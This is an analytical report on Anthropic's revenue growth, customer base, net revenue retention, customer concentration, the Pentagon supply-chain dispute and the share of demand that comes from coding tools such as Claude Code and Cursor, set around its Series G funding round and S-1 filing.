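A growth rate measured over a short period is close to useless for predicting revenue far ahead. If the pace of the six weeks before the round had continued for a year, Anthropic's run rate would have multiplied about fortyfold, to some $600 billion. Rates measured over longer periods also lead to implausible figures, but later. Tenfold annual growth from February 2026 gives $140 billion in 2027, $1.4 trillion in 2028 and $14 trillion in 2029, which is nearly half of annual US output. Growth had to slow well before then, but three years of past growth don't show when.

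One slow quarter is weak evidence that rapid growth has ended. Revenue grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, almost the same rate as in the third quarter of 2026, yet the first two quarters of 2026 were the fastest on record. But this is only one precedent, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue in late 2025 was an eighth of what it later became.

Annual multiples are also slow to reflect a change in growth. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was still more than twelve times that of a year earlier, even though the run rate was barely changing. Anthropic could claim tenfold growth for the calendar year 2026 if its run rate reached $90 billion by the end of December, an increase of only 11% in two months. To make the same claim on the anniversary of the round, it would need a run rate of $140 billion by 12 February 2027.

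Growth in the nine months after February 2026 made the revenue part of the forecast behind the price much easier to meet. Coatue projected a run rate of $224 billion for 2031. If that is a year-end figure, Anthropic had to grow about 60% a year from its February run rate of $14 billion to reach it. From $81 billion, it has to grow about 22% a year. If customers cut their spending by a third and the run rate fell to $54 billion, the required growth would still be only about 32% a year. Investors buying in February could not have counted on this growth, and it does not make the evidence they had any stronger.

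## Business customers and how firmly they were tied to Claude

The case for the Series G price relied on businesses staying with Claude and spending more on it. Having an account with Anthropic, spending heavily, and owing future payments under a contract are different things, though people often confuse them. Suppose a bank signs up for the smallest self-service plan of Claude for Enterprise, which, according to Sacra, costs $20 a month for each of at least 20 seats, billed annually. This commits the bank to $4,800 a year. Its engineers then build a fraud-checking system on Claude and use $100,000 worth of tokens a month. The bank is now a million-dollar customer, but it is still committed to paying only the seat fees, and it could move the system to another company's model next month.

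Anthropic did not explain in February how it defined an enterprise customer. It counted large customers by spending, so a ten-person start-up with a popular app could qualify while a multinational still trying Claude out might not. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the later count in the S-1 also includes "prosumers", individuals who buy software for professional use. Few individuals can be spending $100,000 a year on Claude, so including them hardly changes the count, but the total is not a number of large companies.

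### Customer counts in February and in the S-1

In September 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 300,000 business customers. In its February announcement it gave no total and reported only on larger accounts. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million on an annualised basis, and the number spending over $100,000 had risen sevenfold.

Five hundred customers spending $1 million each would bring in $500 million, less than 4% of the $14 billion run rate. The rest could have come from the same 500 customers spending far more than $1 million each or from hundreds of thousands of small ones, and an investor would value those two businesses differently. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that Anthropic had published nothing on customer concentration before the S-1.

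Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose about elevenfold over the same year, while the number of large customers rose sevenfold. Unless revenue from small customers grew fastest, the average large customer was also spending more.

Anthropic claimed that eight of the Fortune 10 were customers, but this shows only that they had accounts. A company of that size could count as a customer if one department was running a trial. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, were both on the latest Fortune list, and both invest in Anthropic and sell Claude through their cloud services.

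The S-1 gave fuller counts, but on a different basis.

| | February 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the count | Annualised spending | Revenue over the previous twelve months |
| Customers above $100,000 | Seven times as many as a year earlier | More than 11,900 |
| Customers above $1 million | More than 500 | More than 1,900 |
| Customers above $10 million | No figure | About 250 |

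If Anthropic annualised each customer's spending with the 28-day formula that Willison quoted, a company paying by the token reached the $1 million threshold by spending about $77,000 in four weeks. A trailing twelve-month count includes only customers who spent at least $1 million over the past year. A company that began using Claude in July 2026 and spent $200,000 a month would have an annualised figure of well over $2 million by the end of September, but a trailing figure of only $600,000. A company that spent $1.5 million in late 2025 and then stopped would still appear in the trailing count the following September, although its annualised figure would be zero.

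When spending is growing fast, the trailing count is stricter than the annualised one. A customer whose spending grows tenfold over a year at a steady rate must be spending at an annualised pace of about $2.6 million before its trailing total reaches $1 million. The increase from 500 to 1,900 therefore probably understates how many million-dollar customers Anthropic gained after the round.

Neither count measures signed contracts. In June 2026 PitchBook (2026), which provides data on private companies, reported that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers above $1 million in "annual contract value", meaning what customers have agreed to pay each year. Anthropic's February figure instead measured spending, much of which customers were free to stop.

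Using the S-1, Sacra calculates that the 11,900 customers above $100,000 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, over the twelve months to September 2026, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the other 26%, or roughly $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro.

### Usage, subscriptions and seats

Metered use made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, almost the same share as in the first half. Subscriptions made up the other 21%, or $6.9 billion.

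The split between businesses and consumers is less certain, because businesses buy subscriptions too. Before the S-1, the investment firm InterCapital estimated the business share at about 85%, and PitchBook estimated the enterprise share at 80%. If all metered revenue came from businesses, InterCapital's figure would mean that consumers supplied about 15% of revenue and business subscriptions about 6%. Some individual developers pay by the token, so the consumer share could be somewhat higher.

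Even an enterprise subscription may commit the customer to only a small part of its spending. On the self-service plan, the seat fee covers an employee's access, and Anthropic charges separately for tokens. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude for Enterprise users who do not write code average under $75 a month. At the $20 list price, the seat fee would be just over a quarter of a $75 bill.

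That average helps in judging the large deployments that Anthropic and its partners publicise. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If it paid $75 a month for each of them, it would spend about $420 million a year. The real figure is probably much lower, since many employees rarely open the tools they are given and a buyer of that size can expect a discount. Anthropic's five largest customers, by comparison, paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026, so a deployment to hundreds of thousands of people can bring in less revenue than one company that runs its product on Claude.

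PwC, one of Deloitte's main competitors, uses Claude internally and builds it into services for clients. Sacra cites a PwC report that the time taken by one underwriting process, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a risk and at what price, fell from ten weeks to ten days. A client that saves that much time has a reason to keep paying even without a long contract. But PwC sells such projects, so it has an interest in reporting large savings, and redesigning the process may have saved much of the time regardless of the model used.

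### Net revenue retention

Net revenue retention measures how much a group of existing customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier. Suppose a supplier had three customers last September, who spent $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000. This September the first spends $290,000, the second still spends $60,000 and the third has left. A new customer spends $500,000, but the calculation ignores it because it was not in the original group:

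($290,000 + $60,000 + $0) ÷ $200,000 = 175%

The supplier has lost one customer in three and still reports retention far above 100%.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September 2026, according to Rijo. For most software companies, 120% is a strong result. In June, PitchBook had made a deliberately conservative estimate of 140%, with an upper bound of 170% until the S-1 provided better data. The reported figure was more than five times that upper bound.

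The 900% figure is strong evidence that existing customers were spending more. Third-quarter revenue was $1.4 billion in 2025 and $17.0 billion in 2026. If the figure compares those two quarters, customers from the first supplied about $12.4 billion of revenue in the second, or 73%. If it compares the twelve-month periods ending in September, their share was about 70%. Most of the year's growth therefore came from companies already using Claude, which supports Anthropic's February claim about expanding customers.

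The expansion went well beyond Anthropic's five largest customers, which supplied about 21% of third-quarter revenue, or $3.6 billion. Removing all of that from the $12.4 billion leaves $8.9 billion, still more than six times Anthropic's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025. But the measure weights customers by spending, so the growth could have come mainly from the next few hundred customers, and the figure could be 900% even if many small customers left.

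Retention measures what customers chose to spend, not what they have committed to spend. A customer that increased its use ninefold without a contract can reduce it just as freely. The low starting point also makes the increase look larger. In September 2025 Claude Code had been on general sale for only four months, and many companies were presumably still running trials. A customer can expand from a trial to its whole engineering department only once. Another year at 900% would take the $71 billion run rate of September 2026 to about $640 billion without any new customers.

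The Series G price required far less than that. Coatue projected revenue growth of roughly 50% a year after 2026, which existing customers alone would provide at a retention rate of 150%, within the range PitchBook considered plausible before it had seen the real figure. The uncertainty for investors in February was how long customers would keep increasing their spending, which one year's retention figure is not enough to establish.

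### Surveys and spending data

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 495 American enterprise decision-makers in November 2025. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language model APIs, ahead of OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. In 2023 Menlo had put Anthropic at 12% and OpenAI at 50%.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, listed by the company among the significant investors in the Series G, so it gains if others believe the result, though that does not make the result wrong. A survey of 495 people can also easily miss a few of the companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars and account for much of the market. Respondents reported or estimated their spending rather than providing invoices. The API market is also where Anthropic is strongest, since OpenAI earns a good deal of its business revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions.

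Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, uses transaction data in its AI Index to measure the share of its American business customers that pay each AI supplier. In January 2026, roughly a fifth paid Anthropic and over a third paid OpenAI.

Ramp has tens of thousands of customers, and its index does not rely on their memory of what they spent. But technology companies and start-ups are overrepresented among those customers. The index also counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm spending $10 million, and it can miss Claude purchases made through a cloud marketplace or as part of other software.

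The two results are compatible because Ramp counts paying accounts and Menlo estimates spending. OpenAI had more business customers, while Anthropic's customers spent more through the API. That fits the S-1, in which a small fraction of customers supplies three quarters of revenue. Ramp and Menlo both support the claim that businesses were adopting Claude quickly, but neither measures how much spending customers had committed to in advance.

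### Dependence on a few large customers

In 2025, two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million, according to QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology publication that drew on Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. QbitAI also cites an earlier report in The Information that the two largest customers had provided about $1.2 billion, or 30%, of revenue when Anthropic's run rate was about $4 billion. Anthropic has not named the customers. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let users choose between Claude and rival models.

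So Series G investors were buying a stake in a company that had earned nearly a quarter of the previous year's revenue from two customers. Either customer could have reduced Anthropic's sales by a tenth if it switched suppliers, and a customer that large can also demand lower prices.

Anthropic relied less on its largest customers after the funding round. Two customers supplied nearly 25% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, and the five largest together supplied 25%. The share from the five largest was 21% in the third quarter, down from about 29% in the first half, as implied by the nine-month figure.

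If the top five customers' share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose only about 6% in the third, from about $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, while revenue from everyone else grew by more than 60%. On these figures, much of the summer slowdown came from the biggest accounts, and Anthropic was becoming less dependent on them partly because their spending had nearly stopped growing. The percentages are rounded, however, and the five largest customers may not have been the same companies throughout.

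### Revenue without long-term commitments

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that much of its revenue lacks long-term customer commitments, while its own contracts for computing capacity can require payment for years. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, calls this one of the filing's most consequential warnings. According to the draft prospectus, many of Anthropic's large customers had no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at will.

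According to its accounts, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet earned) on 30 September 2026. This equals about ten weeks of sales at that month's annual run rate of $71 billion, and some of it may not fall due for several years. Customers may have committed to more than this, because accounting rules allow a company to leave out contracts of a year or less.

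There is some evidence that customers were becoming more willing to commit. Total commitments grew by 28% in the quarter, from $10.8 billion. But revenue grew by 47% over the same period and the run rate by much less, so it is hard to tell whether commitments were growing faster than sales.

A short contract also matters less when switching is difficult for other reasons. A company that has built Claude into its software has written instructions for it, connected it to internal data and tested the results, and would have to repeat much of that work to change models. QbitAI notes this difficulty, and a smaller Menlo survey in mid-2025 offers some support. Only 11% of the companies in it had changed their model supplier in the previous year. That survey has the same conflict of interest as the later one, and it covered a period when Anthropic was gaining ground.

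A company can move its spending without closing its account. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which performs best. Once a business has connected both, switching a task from one to the other may take little more than a change of settings and some testing. Ramp's index would still count the business as an Anthropic customer, even if most of its spending had moved to another supplier.

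Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra. A better Claude model might not win that spending back, because Spellbook presumably objected to paying a competitor. Anthropic faces this risk in every field where it sells models to software companies and finished products to their customers.

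Anthropic's results in 2026 fit a business whose customers can move some of their spending quickly but seldom leave altogether. Revenue growth slowed sharply over the summer, when, according to Mowshowitz, rivals had the stronger models, and the run rate picked up again in October. Long contracts would have made growth steadier, but customers would also have been slower to expand in the spring. The lack of long commitments probably helped Anthropic win revenue so fast, because a manager can try a metered service without first asking for a three-year budget.

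### Customers who broke the rules

Anthropic's enforcement of its rules also put some revenue at risk. The 5% to 7% of revenue that came from customers breaking those rules amounts to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) says the figure is not a forecast of lost business. Some customers may change their behaviour and stay, and Anthropic has not estimated how much revenue stricter enforcement would cost or when.

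However, the estimate covers only violations that Anthropic found, so the true share could be larger. Even losing the whole 7% at once would have cost Anthropic much less revenue than it added in a typical quarter. The loss would be more serious if the offenders included one of the five largest customers, but nothing in the published figures suggests that.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

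The first severe test of customers' loyalty came about two weeks after the round, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The designation was meant to keep Claude out of military contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law did not allow this broader ban, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude for non-military work.

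On Anthropic's reading, a manufacturer that sold to both the Pentagon and the public had to keep Claude out of its defence contracts but could continue using it elsewhere. On Hegseth's reading, it had to drop Claude entirely or lose its military customers. A cautious legal department might tell staff to stop using Claude until a court had settled the question.

Some customers acted within days. In a court declaration dated 9 March, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, said that one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competing model, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. He added that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. Smith made these statements under oath, but Anthropic was trying to show the court serious harm, and expected revenue is easier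 to overstate than sales already made.

A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law, and the S-1 still listed the dispute as a risk in October, as Nolan reports.

The designation had no visible effect on total revenue, which grew by 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after it took effect. Krishna Rao's estimate of billions in lost revenue for 2026 could still be right, because sales might have grown even faster without the designation, and the March ruling may have prevented some of the damage. A loss of $3 billion would be about 6% of the year's likely revenue of $54 billion, small enough to go unnoticed amid growth elsewhere. Most business customers evidently kept using Claude, although few had long contracts requiring them to.

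## Coding as the largest source of demand

Software development probably brought Anthropic more revenue than any other kind of work. The company sold Claude Code, its programming agent, to developers and their employers, and it sold access to its models to companies such as Cursor and GitHub, which built competing tools on them. Of these two sources, the February announcement gave a revenue figure only for Claude Code.

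### How Claude Code works through a task

Suppose a developer at an online shop finds that the site rejects discount codes typed in lower case. The developer opens Claude Code in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and asks it to fix this. Claude Code sends the request to a Claude model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model can use. The model returns an instruction to search the shop's code for the word "discount". Claude Code runs the search on the developer's computer and sends back the results. The model then reads the relevant files and drafts a plan to convert every code to capitals before checking it. It edits the files and runs the shop's tests. One fails because another part of the site relied on the old behaviour. The model reads the error message, changes that part too and runs the tests again. When they pass, Claude Code shows the developer the changes.

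Claude Code calls the model at every step of a task, whereas a chatbot would answer the same request once, with code that the developer must paste in and test. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Claude Code resends the whole exchange each time, including every file and error message so far.

The table compares the cost of two hypothetical jobs, a chat and a Claude Code task. In the chat, a 1,000-token question gets a 300-token answer. The Claude Code task takes 20 calls to the model. The first call includes 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, each later call adds 3,000, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's newest model in February 2026, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic discounted repeated text, charging $6.25 per million tokens to store it but only $0.50 per million each time the model reread it.

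| | Chat question | Claude Code task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 20 |
| New input tokens | 1,000 | 77,000 |
| Reread input tokens | 0 | 893,000 |
| Output tokens | 300 | 10,000 |
| **Cost** | **$0.0125** | **$1.18** |

The task uses about 750 times as many tokens as the question and costs about 94 times as much. Without the discount on repeated text, the task would cost $5.10. Long tasks cost disproportionately more because each additional call includes a longer history. Doubling the number of calls to 40 would more than triple the input, from 970,000 tokens to 3.1 million.

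Measured costs are similar. *Claude Code*, a profile on the coding-agent tracking site Amplifying, lists results from 358 tasks in a coding test by Artificial Analysis. With Opus 4.6 at medium effort, Claude Code averaged 7 minutes, 2.2 million tokens and $1.27 per task. That is 58 cents per million tokens, barely above the price of rereading text, so most of those tokens were text the model had already processed.

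Handing 20 such tasks a day to Claude Code would cost a developer's employer about $25. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) puts the full cost of a typical American knowledge worker at $350 to $500 a day. At that rate, Claude Code would pay for itself by saving roughly half an hour of an eight-hour day. Programmers usually cost more than that, so it would need to save them even less time.

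### From general release to $2.5 billion

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. By August its annualized revenue was nearly $400 million and had doubled within weeks, VentureBeat reported. It reached $1 billion within six months of launch, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic put the figure at over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total.

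Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled in the six weeks between 1 January and the funding round, so it must have started the year at about $1.25 billion or less, some 14% of Anthropic's total run rate at the time. It then supplied about a quarter of the $5 billion that Anthropic added to its run rate over those six weeks. Investors had very little history from which to judge whether the new users would stay.

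Weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, so revenue grew mainly because more people used Claude Code. Average spending per user could have risen only modestly, though new users often spend little at first, which may have hidden a larger rise among existing users. Business subscriptions quadrupled, and enterprise use made up over half of Claude Code's revenue, or at least $1.25 billion a year.

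Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the $2.5 billion. A Claude Pro subscription covers both the chatbot and Claude Code, so when a subscriber uses both, Anthropic has to divide one fee between the two products. Assigning more of that fee to Claude Code would raise its figure without changing the company's total.

### Coding tools built on Claude

Claude Code's 18% leaves out developers who used Claude through another company's product. One such product is Cursor, a program for writing code with AI help. When a user asks it to change a file, Cursor can send the request to Claude through the API and pay Anthropic for the tokens. GitHub's Copilot assistant also offers Claude. Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor* traces Anthropic's growth in early 2025 to this kind of use, through Cursor and two services that build software from plain-language requests, Bolt.new and Vercel's v0.

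VentureBeat's sources named Cursor and GitHub Copilot as the two customers behind $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion run rate in 2025. Adding Claude Code's $400 million gives $1.6 billion, which is 40% of the $4 billion, or just under a third of the $5 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by August. Both percentages understate coding's share of revenue because they omit smaller coding tools and companies whose own programmers used the API directly.

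*The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a Cursor employee, who said that Cursor alone had once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. This is hard to believe given Cursor's size. At the start of 2025, Cursor's annual revenue was about $100 million and Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion, so Cursor would have supplied about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue even if it had paid Anthropic everything it earned. By May, Cursor was at $500 million and Anthropic was approaching $3 billion, which raises that maximum share to about 17%. Cursor could also have spent investors' money on Claude, but it is unlikely to have spent enough to reach 40%.

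For February 2026 the best available estimate combines Claude Code with the two customers that each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If those were Cursor and GitHub, and their shares had held steady, they were paying about $3.4 billion a year between them:

$2.5 billion + $3.4 billion = $5.9 billion, or 42% of $14 billion

The two customers' shares of Anthropic's revenue had probably fallen somewhat. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Cursor passed $2 billion in annualised revenue at about this time, and Cursor would have had to pay Anthropic more than four fifths of that to make up 12% of Anthropic's revenue. If the two customers' combined share had fallen to 15%, coding would account for 33% of Anthropic's revenue.

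Menlo Ventures' surveys suggest a larger share. In November 2025, Menlo put Anthropic at 40% of enterprise spending on language models and 54% of the coding portion of that spending, according to AllMind. MindStudio's *Claude Code Is Doing $2.5B in Annualized Revenue* cites another Menlo estimate, that coding made up 51% of enterprise use of generative AI. If all three figures described the same market, coding would supply 69% of Anthropic's enterprise revenue (0.54 × 0.51 ÷ 0.40). They probably do not, because the 51% measures use rather than spending. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic. A range from a third to two thirds is still reasonable, and even a third is nearly twice the share that the announcement credited to Claude Code.

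### The estimate of 4% of public commits

Anthropic cited "a recent analysis" for its claim that Claude Code wrote 4% of public GitHub commits. The analysis was an article by O'Laughlin and colleagues that SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published a week before the funding round. They also forecast that the share would exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. The article promotes a financial model of Anthropic and its suppliers that SemiAnalysis sells, so the firm gained from readers' interest in Claude Code, though it did not need the number to be high as an investor in Anthropic would.

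O'Laughlin and colleagues cite GitHub as their source, and they presumably counted commits containing the line that Claude Code adds by default to name Claude as a co-author. Anyone can search public GitHub projects for that line. This method rarely counts work that Claude had no part in, but the line is the same whether Claude Code wrote the whole change or only finished one that a programmer had mostly written.

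Counting signatures also misses a good deal of code written with Claude. Developers can turn the signature off. Teams often combine several commits into one before adding them to the main version of a program, which can reduce many signed commits to one or remove the signature altogether. Code written with Claude in Cursor or Copilot does not carry Claude Code's signature. The largest omission is code in private repositories, where banks, manufacturers and most software companies keep their programs. The 4% covers only public repositories, where Anthropic's best-paying customers do little of their work.

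The count is also unstable. Amplifying, which runs a similar search, warns that such estimates can swing by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next. It found 2.5 million signed commits in the week to 23 August 2026, 48% fewer than a week earlier, though usage is unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly.

The claim that the 4% had doubled in a month was more useful for valuing Anthropic's shares than the 4% itself. The omissions matter less for a trend, provided they stay roughly constant, and the doubling is consistent with Anthropic's own figures for users and revenue. The 4% figure has no direct connection to revenue, because a student on a $20 plan can publish hundreds of small commits in a month, while a bank's engineers spend thousands of dollars on one private program.

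### Fixed fees and heavy users

Individual developers could use Claude Code through Claude Pro at $20 a month or Claude Max at $100 or $200. These plans limit use over each five-hour period, and a subscriber who reaches the limit can wait or pay API prices for more. At $1.27 a task, $200 buys 157 tasks through the API, or about seven per working day, and a full-time programmer on the $200 plan could easily do more.

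The heaviest users could do far more. An internal Cursor analysis obtained by Forbes estimated that a $200 subscriber could use up to $2,000 worth of computing a month in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* adds that another person who had seen similar analyses put the later figure at about $5,000. At the average cost above, $5,000 pays for about 130 tasks every day of the month. Only someone running several agents at once would come near that, so the figure is a maximum and a poor guide to the average subscriber's use.

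Cursor was also estimating a competitor's costs from outside. If it used API prices, Anthropic's actual cost was lower, but it would have had to be below 4% of those prices for Anthropic to break even on a user Cursor estimated at $5,000 of compute.

The $2.5 billion run rate includes the $200 fee rather than the $5,000 of computing, so subsidised use does not inflate it. Subsidies do make the demand less secure, because someone who runs agents all night for a fixed fee may run far fewer, or switch to a competitor, if Anthropic tightens its limits. This risk lies mainly with individuals and small teams, since enterprise customers who pay by the token bring in more revenue with each additional task.

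### Cursor as customer and rival

Before Claude Code came out, Anthropic executives privately assured Cursor's leaders that they saw the product mainly as research and had no big sales plans for it, a person who knew of the talks told Goel and Rollet. By February 2026, Claude Code's run rate was about $500 million higher than Cursor's, and developers were posting that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code.

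Some of Claude Code's growth therefore replaced revenue that Anthropic already had. When a developer left Cursor for a $200 Claude plan, Anthropic gained a subscription but lost what Cursor had been paying for that developer's tokens. If the developer was a heavy user, Anthropic might have earned less than before. But it gained a direct relationship with a customer whom Cursor could otherwise have moved to another model.

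Cursor had reason to depend less on Anthropic, which in 2025 had cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. On 5 January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called what one employee described as an emergency meeting and announced that the company needed its own model. Cursor had already released a first coding model, Composer, and its executives decided to put more effort into the series to reduce the company's reliance on the leading labs. Cursor built Composer on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and mainly used those of the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 1.5 became the second most popular model on Cursor's platform and cost Cursor much less to run than Anthropic's large models.

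In April Cursor agreed to partner with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which supplied computing power and took an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. By late August SpaceX had bought it, and Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, a model built jointly with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). In less than eight months, Cursor had gone from being one of Anthropic's largest customers to being part of a company that wants to build leading models of its own.

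OpenAI responded by ending its contract with Cursor. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and it proposed a shutoff date of 12 November 2026. The withdrawal could lead some Cursor users to switch to Claude, but SpaceX has a strong incentive to steer them to Grok or Composer first.

Losing Cursor would have hurt Anthropic far less than the employee's figure of 40% to 50% suggests. Even at 12% of the February run rate, Cursor was worth about $1.7 billion a year, and Anthropic's run rate rose by $5 billion in the following three or four weeks. Spending by Anthropic's five largest customers nearly stopped growing in the third quarter of 2026. If Cursor was one of the five, that would be consistent with a move to Composer.

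Cursor's business shows that corporate customers for AI coding can be loyal to a tool rather than to a model. Individuals left for Claude Code, but large companies, which supplied about 60% of Cursor's revenue, mostly stayed, and its annualised revenue doubled again to $4 billion by June. Programmers at those companies still used AI heavily, but Cursor increasingly decided whose AI they used.

### Codex and open-weight models

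OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent, in April 2025, two months after Claude Code appeared. GPT-5, released that August, was the first serious test of Anthropic's position. Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT* put GPT-5's average cost at 40% to 45% of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-priced model, and 15% of the cost of Opus 4.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real problems reported on GitHub, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. The programming-tool makers Cursor and JetBrains made GPT-5 their default model.

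Anthropic's recognised revenue rose by 48% in the following quarter, and its share of the coding market in Menlo's surveys rose from 42% in mid-2025 to 54% in November. Menlo surveyed different groups each time, 150 technical leaders and then 495 decision-makers, so the size of that increase is uncertain. Revenue growth had been faster before GPT-5, at 76%, and competition from a cheaper model of equal quality may partly explain the slowdown. Still, most of the spending stayed with Anthropic that autumn, when customers who cared mainly about price would have left, and this was the best evidence of durable demand that investors had in February.

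Anthropic cut the price of a million output tokens from its Opus models from $75 in August 2025 to $25 by February 2026, and to $20 with Opus 5.5 that autumn. At that price, a customer had to buy 3.75 times as many tokens as in August 2025 to spend the same amount. Customers evidently bought many more than that, because Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic also began selling a more expensive model, Fable 5.1, at $50 per million output tokens, so customers who wanted its best model were not paying less than in February.

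Open-weight models put more pressure on the cheaper end. The table shows different models' results on the same coding test in June 2026, all with Claude Code as the agent.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 77.2 | $4.62 | 18 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 67.2 | $1.60 | 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 51.3 | $1.27 | 7 min |
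| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 50.5 | $0.76 | 42 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.1 | $0.35 | 18 min |

Four months after the round, DeepSeek's model scored nearly as high as the February version of Opus at little more than a quarter of the cost, though it took longer. By then Anthropic had Opus 4.8, which scored 17 points higher than DeepSeek's model at $1.60 a task. Anthropic can charge several times its cheapest rivals' prices while it stays this far ahead, but it has to keep training new models to keep that lead.

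Claude Code doesn't require developers to use Claude. It uses Claude by default, but the testers could connect it to a rival's model, and customers can do the same. A customer who does this keeps the tool, but Anthropic earns nothing from the tokens.

By late 2026 the alternatives were better and easier for a cautious company to adopt. Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July. Sacra reports that American computing firms such as Fireworks offered it on machines in the United States and promised not to keep customer data. This addresses one common objection to Chinese models, that a company's code would end up in China.

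Claude Code was still ahead of its rivals in August by some public measures. Amplifying ranked it first among 35 coding agents, with 43% of the downloads it tracked from npm, a public library of software packages. Downloads are free and many are automated, so they indicate wide adoption but are a poor measure of spending. Amplifying's profile of Claude Code still listed its run rate as $2.5 billion, the figure Anthropic had given in February. Morningstar's analyst nevertheless called Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth, which is plausible given how fast the company grew in the spring.

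### More code and finished software

Customers pay Anthropic for tokens, but they want working software. Suppose a team uses agents to triple the code it writes but releases only 50% more software. Each release then takes twice as much code as before (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), and the token bill grows faster than the benefit.

Writing code is only one step towards a release. Someone also has to decide what to build, check that the code is safe, and get approval to ship it. An agent that triples the speed of writing code does not speed up security review by the same amount. Some of the additional code also has value that is not reflected in the number of releases, since a company may use it for internal tools, tests, or repairs to an old system that customers never see.

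Public GitHub data also raise doubts about quality. Amplifying found that developers accepted 92% of the changes Claude Code proposed over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. But they accepted the median change after only 20 minutes, and in a sample of the changes, just 32% had been reviewed by someone other than the author. The share was 44% in projects that belonged to companies or had some public following. Often, the person who asked for the code also approved it, probably after a quick look.

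Anthropic earns the same from a token whether or not the code ships, so unused code has no immediate effect on its revenue, but it matters when customers review their budgets. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies in June as entering a phase of "sticker shock" over AI bills, and an early investor in Anthropic told Axios that this was a risk worth watching. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not just coding tools, and programming teams may use AI to build more rather than spend less.

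Few finance departments would have looked closely at spending of $25 a day per developer. But twenty tasks a day with Opus 4.8 at maximum effort cost about $92 per developer, or about $23,000 over a 250-day working year. For 1,000 developers that comes to $23 million, enough for a finance director to ask how much more software the company has shipped.

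## Claude Opus 4.6 and Cowork, and the move from code to office work

An agent that reads files, runs commands and keeps working until it finishes a job has uses well beyond programming. Analysts build forecasts from folders of spreadsheets, lawyers check contracts against standard terms, and salespeople turn call notes into proposals. If Claude could do such work as well as it fixed bugs, Anthropic could sell to far more people than just programmers. This was the fifth premise of the case for the Series G price. Cowork, an agent for office tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, a new model, both launched in the weeks before the round and supported this premise.

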